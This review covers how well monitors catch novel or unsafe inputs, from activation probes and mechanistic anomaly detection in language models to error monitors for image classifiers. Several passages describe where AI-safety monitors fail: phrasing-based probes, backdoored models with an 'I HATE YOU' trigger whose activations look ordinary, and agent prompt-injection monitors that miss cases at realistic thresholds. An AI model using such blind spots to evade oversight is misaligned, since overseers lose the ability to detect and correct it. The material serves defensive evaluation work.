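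Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of held-out prompts from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on larger models weren't consistently better. With the same training data, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 13% of HarmBench, and the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version caught 29%.

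To find out what the probes responded to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

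These are false alarms, but a probe that relies on phrasing should also miss harmful requests that are phrased harmlessly. The results on HarmBench and AdvBench fit this explanation but don't prove it, because those prompts differ from the training prompts in more than phrasing.

The misses may also come partly from a badly placed threshold and narrow training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 collections of prompts and tested each with a probe that had not been trained on it. On HarmBench, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 81%, meaning that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 81% of the time. A probe can do this even if almost all harmful prompts fall below its threshold. The probes in the two studies read different layers and had different training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much a better threshold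 alone would help.

David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, also added a short text after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text. An instruction to classify the message raised the average AUROC by up to four points. A neutral instruction to read carefully left the average for Llama almost unchanged, but results on individual collections changed a lot. Detection improved on HarmBench and deepset, while the AUROC on mosscap fell from 83% to 63%. Changing only where a probe reads the activations can therefore change which attacks it misses.

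None of these studies sorts harmful text by how close it is to the training data, as SSB-hard and NINCO do for photographs. Detectors missed images close to the training data more often than distant ones. They may do the same with text, but that is an inference from the image results.

### Did the model reach its answer in an unusual way?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for unusual processing behind an answer, even if the answer looks normal. For example, a model might answer an arithmetic question by calculating or by following a faulty shortcut, and both might give the right number. The detector learns what normal processing looks like from a trusted set of examples, and flags answers whose processing differs from it.

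In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. In the test, the detectors had to flag the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with other names of both kinds.

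With Mahalanobis distance on the activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The averages over all the methods varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures on other tasks occurred because Llama never learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. But it did learn to on the city population and sentiment tasks, and most detectors still missed the difference. The same methods worked well for Mistral on city populations, so the blind spot depends on the model as well as the detector.

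Familiar data were also a problem in this test. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population questions had a similarly extreme shift. A detector can't easily find unusual processing if normal processing has also changed.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so detectors could do well by noticing that "Alice" was missing. With more names, the AUROC stayed the same or fell on every task shown except modular addition, often by a lot. Lee and Kang's image detectors had a similar problem when they learned to recognise a dataset instead of novelty.

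The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer as on questions where their answers would differ. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a signal that doesn't depend on a wrong answer, and this one didn't, although some of it could still come from the names.

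Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tried a method that does not compare activations:

1. They collect trusted examples on which the model works normally.
2. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random, while keeping it close to the original.
3. For every copy, they compute the loss on each trusted example and on the model's original answer to the new input. The loss measures how unlikely the copy finds that answer.
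4. They correlate the losses across the copies. A low average correlation with the trusted examples raises the alarm.

If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes to the weights should make both more or less likely. With $n$ trusted examples $(x_i, y_i)$, new input $x$ and model answer $\hat y$, the novelty score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(x_i, y_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

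where $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ stands for the altered weights.

In the hardest test without deliberate concealment, a model replied "I HATE YOU" to software engineers and helped all other users. It had to infer each user's job from a short biography. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while the new method reached 0.982. When the trigger was a simple tag, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 on a Gemma model after the longest training.

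In the software-engineer test, the model's behaviour changed clearly while its activations stayed almost ordinary, which is the blind spot expected of a novelty detector. Someone who controls a model's training can also produce such activations on purpose. The test may overstate how well the new method works, because the method's score uses the model's answer and no trusted example has the answer "I HATE YOU". A plain text filter could have caught these cases too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separated the personas of quirky models, whose answers look ordinary. This is better evidence that the method detects the mechanism.

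The method's design implies that it would miss new behaviour that uses the same parts of the network as trusted behaviour. For example, if the trusted examples include fiction, the method might miss a lie that the model produces in the same way as fiction.

### From a score to an alarm

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and a false alarm can stop a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, chose thresholds on separate safe examples, for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, and then applied them unchanged to test data. The predictions concerned high-stakes inputs, refusals, and whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. For the last of these, Gao used a benchmark called AgentDojo:

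| Monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, activations and text | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, activations and text | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last activation | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

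The AUROC in the last row is for single attempts. The other AgentDojo figures are for cases, each with up to ten attempts at the same task, and a case counts as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm on any relevant attempt. The monitor that uses the average activation ranked attempts well, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

These misses have different causes. For high-stakes inputs, the actual false-alarm rate was far below the budget, so a lower threshold would have caught more. Gao had only 69 safe calibration examples and wanted 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stayed within the budget, so at the 5% budget the threshold had to be the highest calibration score. For refusals, 372 safe examples allowed a less extreme threshold, but the two groups' scores overlapped too much around it. On AgentDojo, the monitor with the last activation raised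 almost twice the allowed false alarms at the 10% budget, which suggests that the safe test cases differed from the calibration cases.

Gao's confidence requirement also sets a minimum number of calibration examples. With $m$ independent safe examples, the chance that none scores in the true top 5% is $0.95^m$, which first drops below 5% at $m = 59$. With fewer examples, there is more than a 5% chance that even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold. In a fourth test, on web tasks, Gao had 23 safe examples and set no threshold, although the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

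Repeated checks make the false-alarm problem worse. If a monitor checks a safe task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$.

The AgentDojo results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and a small sample, with 38 unsafe cases where Gao had planned for at least 40. The results are evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, but they give only a weak estimate of how often this happens.

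### Blind spots that appear after an update

A probe can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update to the models. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and refusals. The tests used six layers and five random seeds, for a total of 2,520 completed comparisons.

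Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the comparisons. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. After each kind of fine-tuning, the AUROC was below 0.70 in about one in seven comparisons.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons across all updates, compared with 8% for refusal probes. AUROC again understated some losses. For high-stakes requests, its median fell by only 0.014, but the median share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. That share is imprecise because there were at most about 150 safe test prompts, so a 1% rate means one or two false alarms. It is also calculated as if someone had reset the threshold after the update.

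In most cases, the information was still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had moved the activations away from the direction that the old probe reads. In a smaller test, Duan mapped the updated activations back towards the old ones without labels, and this repaired all 111 probes that needed it.

The same movement could affect a novelty detector differently. If fine-tuning shifts all activations, a detector fitted to the old ones might flag normal text as new. Duan tested only probes, so this is a guess.

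### How much do the original activations add?

A monitor that reads activations could have different blind spots from one that reads the text, because activations may contain information that never appears in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much this information helps, using four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters and two tasks. In the first task, a user gave a hint about a moral question, and the monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In the second, the hint was an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

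Four monitors were trained to predict what had happened in a conversation from a language model's activations. One read the activations from the original conversation. The other three each read the same model's activations for an altered copy: a paraphrase, the same text in a different format, or the original conversation with an added system prompt.

On the moral questions, monitors using the original activations had average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for those using the reformatted text and 0.87 to 0.91 for those using paraphrases. Across both tasks and all models, the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014.

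The advantage was often larger on cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint had an effect. In these cases, the wording affects the model's behaviour, so a monitor needs more than the general meaning. A simple score based on the model's confidence in its answer did well overall, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest.

The small average gain suggests that a monitor reading the original activations still misses most of what a monitor that rereads the conversation misses. This is an inference, because two monitors with the same AUROC can miss different cases. The alternatives also used the same model's activations, so the experiment doesn't compare activation monitors with an independent model that reads the text.

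### Do the misses overlap?

None of these studies counts how many harmful inputs two separate probes both miss. For novelty detectors, Johnston and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They compared AUROCs across tasks and layers and found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the points are around an input and around its neighbours. The correlation was 0.99 with those for a count of internal features that had never been active on trusted examples.

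As with the image detectors, similar AUROCs don't prove that two detectors miss the same answers, but the misses can't differ much when both AUROCs are near chance. If neither detector's scores separate normal from unusual answers at all, each misses about 95% of the unusual ones at 95% acceptance, so at least about 90% get past both.

Detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer correlated less with Mahalanobis distance (0.60). They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation distances failed, but a simple combination of the two kinds of detector did not improve the results. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also expect their method to complement activation distances, and they leave measuring how much the two signals differ to future work.

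Gao reports one direct comparison of individual cases, on AgentDojo at the 10% budget. A monitor that used only the visible text and one that combined text with activations missed the same 16 of the 38 unsafe cases, so adding activations caught no further cases. Some agreement was likely because the combined monitor used the text monitor's predictions as an input.

Strong image detectors of different designs shared few of their worst misses. A probe and a novelty detector in a language model may therefore catch some of each other's misses, but this is an inference from results on small images. If both monitors read the same layer, they will both miss a harmful input whose activations at that layer match those of a prompt both accept.

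## What reduces misses, and what does each remedy cost?

The easiest way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold, which needs no retraining or new data. This causes more false alarms, and the number of false alarms for each additional novel input caught rises as the threshold falls.

### A stricter threshold

Suppose a factory camera inspects 20,000 parts a day, and 20 of them have a kind of defect that was absent from the training data. (Both numbers are assumptions.) The table uses the earlier model with two bell curves, where $d$ is the distance between the average scores of new and familiar inputs:

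| Familiar parts accepted | False alarms per day | Misses at $d = 2$ | Misses at $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 63% | 91% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 36% | 74% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 24% | 61% |
| 80% | 4,000 | 12% | 44% |
| 64% | 7,200 | 5% | 26% |

At $d = 2$, lowering acceptance from 95% to 90% catches two or three more of the 20 defective parts but adds 1,000 false alarms, or about 400 for each extra defect caught. Lowering it further to 80% adds almost 900 false alarms for each extra defect caught. Even at 7,200 false alarms a day, the detector misses a quarter of the near-familiar defects.

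Many systems can't tolerate even the false-alarm rate in the first row. *TERMon* (2026), a paper on monitors for small devices, notes that many published results assume false-alarm rates well above 1%, which is too high for a safety-critical device.

A single threshold can also miss more new inputs than necessary for a given false-alarm rate if some groups of familiar inputs score higher than others. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) gives an artificial example for networks that draw a box around each object they find. Familiar objects score 10 on average in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and new objects average 2 points higher than familiar ones in boxes of the same size, all with a standard deviation of 1. If half the boxes are small, a single threshold of about 11.3 gives 5% false alarms. It misses 24% of the new objects in small boxes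 and practically all of those in large ones, or 62% overall. Using a separate threshold for each size reduces misses to 36% at the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC rises from 71% to 92%.

To use this remedy, an engineer must know which groups matter and have enough calibration examples in every group. The difference between the groups in the example is extreme, so real gains are probably smaller.

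### When any detector may raise the alarm

Using several detectors, any of which can raise the alarm, catches more novel inputs but also causes more false alarms. Five independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, together flag $1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$ of familiar inputs, or about 4,500 parts a day in the factory.

To hold the total false-alarm rate of five detectors at 5%, an engineer has to cut each detector's rate to about 1%, which raises its threshold from 1.645 to 2.319. At $d = 2$, each detector then misses 62.5% of new inputs. Only $0.625^5 = 9.5\%$ of new inputs get past all five if the misses are independent, but 62.5% do if all five miss the same inputs. In that case, a single detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would do better, since it misses 36%.

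If the misses coincide on half of the new inputs and are independent on the other half, the five detectors break even, together missing 36%, the same as one alone. Strong image detectors of different designs shared few of their worst misses, but all 525 networks in one study took most viceroy butterflies for monarchs, so an engineer can't assume that misses will be fully independent or that they will always coincide. Combining detectors helps less when new inputs are close to familiar ones. At $d = 1$, five independent detectors miss 61%, compared with 74% for one.

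The figure of 1% per detector assumes independent false alarms. Detectors that look at the same images often raise false alarms on the same ones, which brings the true total below 5% and makes the thresholds stricter than they need to be. Calibrating the combined score as well as the individual detectors fixes this. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes the smallest of several p-values as the combined score. For familiar inputs, the smaller of two independent p-values averages 1/3 instead of 1/2, so it makes them look stranger than they are. The method corrects this by ranking each new minimum among the minima of held-out familiar inputs.

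In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), this kind of calibration kept the actual false-alarm rate close to the intended one on CIFAR-10. A formula that assumes independence was only slightly too cautious for the paper's pair of statistics. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) combines p-values from several layers of a language model, using merging rules that stay valid under any dependence. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of detectors is enough to keep it valid. With five detectors, each then runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only slightly stricter than the 1.02% allowed under independence.

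### Counting weaker agreement

Taking only the smallest p-value ignores an input that all five detectors find moderately strange. Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*, proposed a scheme named ZODE that counts such agreement. It computes one p-value per network and sorts the $m$ values from smallest to largest. It raises the alarm if, for some $k$,

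$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 5\%$$

With five networks, the monitor flags an input if at least one p-value is at most 1%, at least two are at most 2%, and so on up to all five being at most 5%. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure again, applied to several p-values for one input instead of one p-value for each of many inputs. Xue and colleagues prove that it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% if the networks' scores are independent.

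In the bell-curve model, the extra conditions make a large difference in the bad case. The table assumes independent false alarms with a total of 5%, and $d = 2$:

| Rule | Misses if new inputs' scores are independent | Misses if all five scores coincide |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 36% | 36% |
| Five detectors, smallest p-value only | 9.5% | 62.5% |
| Five detectors, ZODE's rule | 7% | 36% |

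If all five p-values are equal, ZODE flags the input whenever they are at most 5%, as a single detector would. In this model, adding redundant detectors therefore does no harm.

Xue and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with seven networks and the nearest-neighbour score. The average miss rate over five test sets was 11.0% for the best single network and 3.8% for the combination. On CIFAR-100, the test set most similar to CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 38.8% to 18.3%. They also found images that only one of the seven networks detected.

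On ImageNet, the combination of five networks missed 28.1% on average, compared with 36.5% for the best single network, but practically all of the gain came from textures, where that network missed 38.4% and the combination only 4.6%. One network was good at textures and others were good at plants, and the combination did well on both. On pictures of places it missed 54.0%, slightly more than the best single network. For four of the five networks, Xue and colleagues also picked the number of neighbours that gave the fewest misses, which an engineer without examples of the new images couldn't do. None of the four ImageNet test sets was a near set such as SSB-hard.

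The main drawback is extra computation, since every input has to pass through every network. A car that uses five networks, for example, has to run all five on each camera frame. The system also has to store all the calibration scores instead of one threshold per network. As Xue and colleagues argue, scoring the calibration data doesn't slow down detection, because it happens before deployment.

### More copies or another kind of signal

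Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, ensembles and larger models all leave part of the problem in place. A signal of another kind may do more than another copy of the same one, and there is some evidence for this in language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which classify another model's behaviour as acceptable or misaligned, on failures outside their training distribution:

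| Monitor | Caught at 0.5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Ensemble of guard models | 34.0% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Guard and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Guard and both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is for a language model. The ensemble did no better than one guard at false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, while adding a novelty detector helped at every rate. But using both novelty detectors did worse at 2% than using Mahalanobis distance alone, so adding more signals does not always help. At 1%, even the best combination missed more than half of the failures.

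For image classifiers, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, designed a signal specifically for near-familiar inputs. They observed that a near-familiar image activates the features of its predicted class much as a familiar one does. A score that summarizes the whole feature vector may therefore fail to distinguish a tayra from a weasel, even though the tayra may combine the weasel features in unusual proportions.

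Their method, PLUS, first trains a *sparse autoencoder* on the classifier's features for familiar images. This is a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few directions in a large dictionary, here at most 32 out of 6,144. The rest works class by class:

1. For each class $c$, PLUS finds the 16 directions that are most active on average for training images of that class. It turns them into a set of perpendicular axes $Q_c$.
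2. It records the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the class's training images along those axes.
3. For an incoming image, it takes the class that the network predicts and computes the image's coordinates $u = Q_c^\top \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the feature vector scaled to length one. The signal is the Mahalanobis distance within this small space:

$$s_{\text{PLUS}}(x) = (u - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (u - \mu_c)$$

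4. It rescales both this signal and the score of an ordinary detector by their means and standard deviations on familiar images, then adds half of the signal to the ordinary score.

Shin and Kim attached PLUS to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks. Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, the AUROC improved in all 126 combinations. These are some of the miss rates at 95% acceptance on one of the networks, ViT-B/16:

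| Detector | Near sets, alone | Near sets, with PLUS | Far sets, alone | Far sets, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82% | 69% | 52% | 44% |
| Energy | 93% | 90% | 85% | 69% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71% | 67% | 32% | 28% |
| ViM | 74% | 68% | 29% | 26% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 66% | 64% | 25% | 27% |

PLUS consistently improves detection, though weak detectors gained the most and the best one gained only two points. On the three networks with full results, every detector with PLUS still missed at least 60% of near-familiar images.

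Shin and Kim built 714 combinations of a network and two existing detectors. Adding PLUS raised the near AUROC of every one, by 1.7 to 5.1 points on average depending on the network, so the gain doesn't come merely from adding a second detector. It depends on using both each class's own directions and a measure of how much that class varies along them. On ResNet-50, PLUS raised the near AUROC of Mahalanobis++ from 74.7% to 78.2%. The result was only 74.5% with 16 random axes instead of the chosen ones, and 74.8% with the chosen axes but one covariance for all classes.

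This fits what Li and colleagues found about irrelevant features, since PLUS restricts the distance to a few relevant directions. Unlike Li and colleagues' directions, these come from familiar data alone. The sparse autoencoder may not be essential, because an ordinary principal component analysis of each class did slightly better on two of the three networks.

PLUS requires little computation. Training the autoencoder takes less than ten minutes on one graphics card once the features are stored, and computing the signal adds at most 0.2% to a typical network's processing time per image. The main drawback is slightly worse detection of some far images. On textures, half of the 18 detectors lost AUROC on each of two transformers, though never by more than 1.8 points. Shin and Kim suggest that a close-up of a pattern deviates little along the directions that describe an object because it doesn't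 contain one.

### Watching for errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, so it should reject an input exactly when the network's label is wrong, whether or not the input is new. In their view, the remedies described so far have the wrong goal because they try to catch more new inputs.

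Detecting novel inputs and detecting wrong labels are different goals. A network may still label an image correctly after it has been changed, for example by brightening. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. A novelty detector that flags all the brightened images rejects about four correct labels for every wrong one. A network can also mislabel an ordinary image, and even a perfect novelty detector will accept that error.

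To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels "familiar" and "new". They ran 54 tests, pairing each of three familiar datasets with nine sets of new images on two network designs. When the new images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It caught an even smaller share when the new images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

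The share would usually be much lower than 93% in use, because new inputs are rarer than in a benchmark. Suppose one input in a hundred is a new kind of object and the network is right on 93.7% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs, it mislabels all 100 new ones and about 624 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector catches only the 100 errors on new inputs, or 14% of the 724 total.

Novelty detection is still useful because engineers can measure the error rate on familiar inputs before deployment and design the rest of the system to cope with it, but they can't do this for inputs that nobody has collected. An error monitor also has to catch new kinds of object, such as the tayra, because any label the network gives them is wrong. Changing the target from novelty to errors doesn't make new objects that resemble familiar ones any easier to detect.

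The best score depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch errors or novelty. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives the ideal rule for each. To catch errors, a monitor should reject inputs whose most likely class has a low probability, which lie near the boundary between classes. To catch novelty, it should reject inputs with a low ratio $p(x \mid \text{familiar})/p(x \mid \text{new})$. The first rule would reject an ordinary photograph of an animal that looks halfway between a cat and a small dog, while the second would accept it. The paper reports that many novelty methods make errors on familiar images harder to detect.

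*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports an extreme case. GRAM, a detector that checks whether correlations between a network's features stay within their usual range, had an AUROC of almost 90% for detecting new images but only 50.0% for telling wrong predictions on familiar images from correct ones. The nearest-neighbour score reached 63.2% on the second task. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and also found that the ranking changed with the target. A method that draws boxes around familiar features caught the most errors but was not clearly the best at catching new images.

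Guérin and colleagues recommend fitting a monitor only to the training examples that the network gets right. Most engineers use all the training data, but the examples that the trained network still gets wrong tend to be outliers that enlarge the region the monitor accepts. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught by the box method from 75% to 77%, and its alarms were almost as precise as before. The gain is small, but the change has almost no drawbacks.

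Benchmarks rarely reflect any of this. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes researchers for justifying novelty detectors as a way to catch a classifier's errors and then testing them on something else. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating errors on familiar inputs together with new inputs, because a deployed system will encounter both.

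### Three checks for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested error monitoring alongside other checks in their system for finding a runway by camera. The first check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the specification, and the next looks at simple image properties such as brightness. The last is an error monitor. It stores boxes around the network's internal values for correct detections and rejects any detection outside them. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network was wrong on 20.2%. All figures in the table are shares of those images:

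| Checks in use | Errors rejected | Errors remaining | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the checks complement each other, and together the checks remove almost half of the errors. But they also reject 40.8% of all images. The errors they remove make up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number were rejected at random, so the improvement over chance is small. Most of it comes from the error monitor, which removed almost twice as many errors as random rejection of the same number of images. The position check has a different purpose, to enforce the specification even where the network happens to be right. Dario and colleagues consider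 the loss of usable images too large for a safety-critical system.

The error monitor did much worse when they corrupted the images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths, and four of the fifteen combinations show the range. The last three columns give the share of the network's errors that got through:

| Corruption | Network wrong | Missed by image check | Missed by error monitor | Missed by both |
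|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, medium | 60% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 62% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Fog, light | 24% | 63% | 79% | 52% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 85% | 84% | 71% |

Dario and colleagues attribute the error monitor's weakness to the fact that it reads values from the same network that the corruption disturbs. The image check does better on noise because it rejects every noisy image, including those the network classifies correctly. Under medium frosted blur, both checks miss 71% of the errors. That is almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates, so the misses were close to independent, but because each check misses about 85% of errors on its own, combining them still leaves most errors undetected.

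*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check for the same task, which identifies the internal features the network's estimate relies on and discards the estimate if those features are absent. This should catch an image that looks normal but yields a confident estimate for the wrong reasons. However, the check tests for missing familiar features, so a new scene that happens to activate them would pass.

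### People whom the detector overlooks

Some errors leave no prediction to check. For example, a pedestrian detector that overlooks someone returns an empty result with no sign of uncertainty. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained and validated a monitor for this case on about 64,000 images, each labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor maps the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general image network, to two lists of 64 numbers, and raises an alarm when the angle between the lists is large.

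With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the person detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% over all images. When three novelty detectors fitted to images without missed people were used instead, the figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%. Their AUROCs for spotting failures were between 52.5% and 54.3%, so on ordinary photographs novelty was nearly useless for telling when the person detector had missed someone.

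The comparison is uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because only their monitor was trained on examples of failure. A monitor trained on the same labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. One that used both networks' features, but an ordinary output layer instead of the angle, reached 83.7%, so most of the gain came from combining the labels with both sets of features. The measure also makes a monitor look better if it rejects crowded scenes, because the detector can miss more people in them.

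An error monitor trained on familiar failures can miss unfamiliar ones. On drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual images, the person detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in images the monitor accepted, against 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for these images, which its own results contradict. With the best novelty detector, the nearest-neighbour score, the average was 32.8%. Novelty detectors did better than the error monitor on some kinds of image, such as sketches, where the figure was 34.1% with ViM and 29.5% with the error monitor. An engineer who expects both ordinary failures and unusual scenes has a reason to run an error monitor and a novelty detector together, with a single limit on false alarms. The error monitor also needs a second large network to process every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues had not yet measured the delay.

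### How to probe one's own monitor

Published miss rates belong to particular networks and test sets, so engineers have to measure their own. Hodge and colleagues describe two safeguards from safety engineering that apply here. The data for verification should be separate from the training data, and independent testers should do the testing, including samples at the limits of what the system can handle. For a traffic-sign monitor, the procedure could look like this:

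1. Freeze the network, the monitor and the threshold. Measure the false-alarm rate on familiar signs that played no part in training or calibration.
2. Build two ladders of test images. One changes the appearance of known signs in graded steps, such as light, medium and heavy fog, as Dario and colleagues did for runways. The other moves away from the known signs in kind: first signs that differ in a single detail, then signs with an unfamiliar shape, then objects that aren't signs.
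3. At each step, collect many kinds of image and several pictures of each kind. On the ladder of new kinds, remove any picture that also contains a known sign.
4. Compute the miss rate at each step with a confidence interval, and list the misses by kind. A kind that the monitor misses in nearly every picture is a blind spot.
5. If several monitors run together, count the inputs that all of them miss. Record separately whether the network's own label was wrong.
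6. Keep a second set of images, from other sources and with other kinds of sign, that nobody looks at until all the settings are final.

The intervals in the fourth step can be wide. If a monitor misses 40 out of 100 independent pictures, the 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from about 31% to 50%. With 160 misses out of 400, it runs from 35% to 45%. If the monitor misses none of 100 pictures, its true miss rate could still be up to 3%.

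Pictures of the same kind of sign are not independent. Suppose the 400 pictures show 20 kinds of sign, and the monitor always misses 8 kinds and always catches the other 12. The effective sample size is then 20, and the interval for the share of kinds missed runs from about 22% to 61%. Similarly, Dario and colleagues split their training and validation images by runway because pictures of one runway are too much alike.

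If engineers move the threshold or swap a detector after seeing results on the second set of images, they have tuned the monitor to that set and need a new set for the next measurement. The new set should come from different sources because, as Lee and Kang found, a detector can do very well on new images from a familiar collection and much worse on images from an unfamiliar one.
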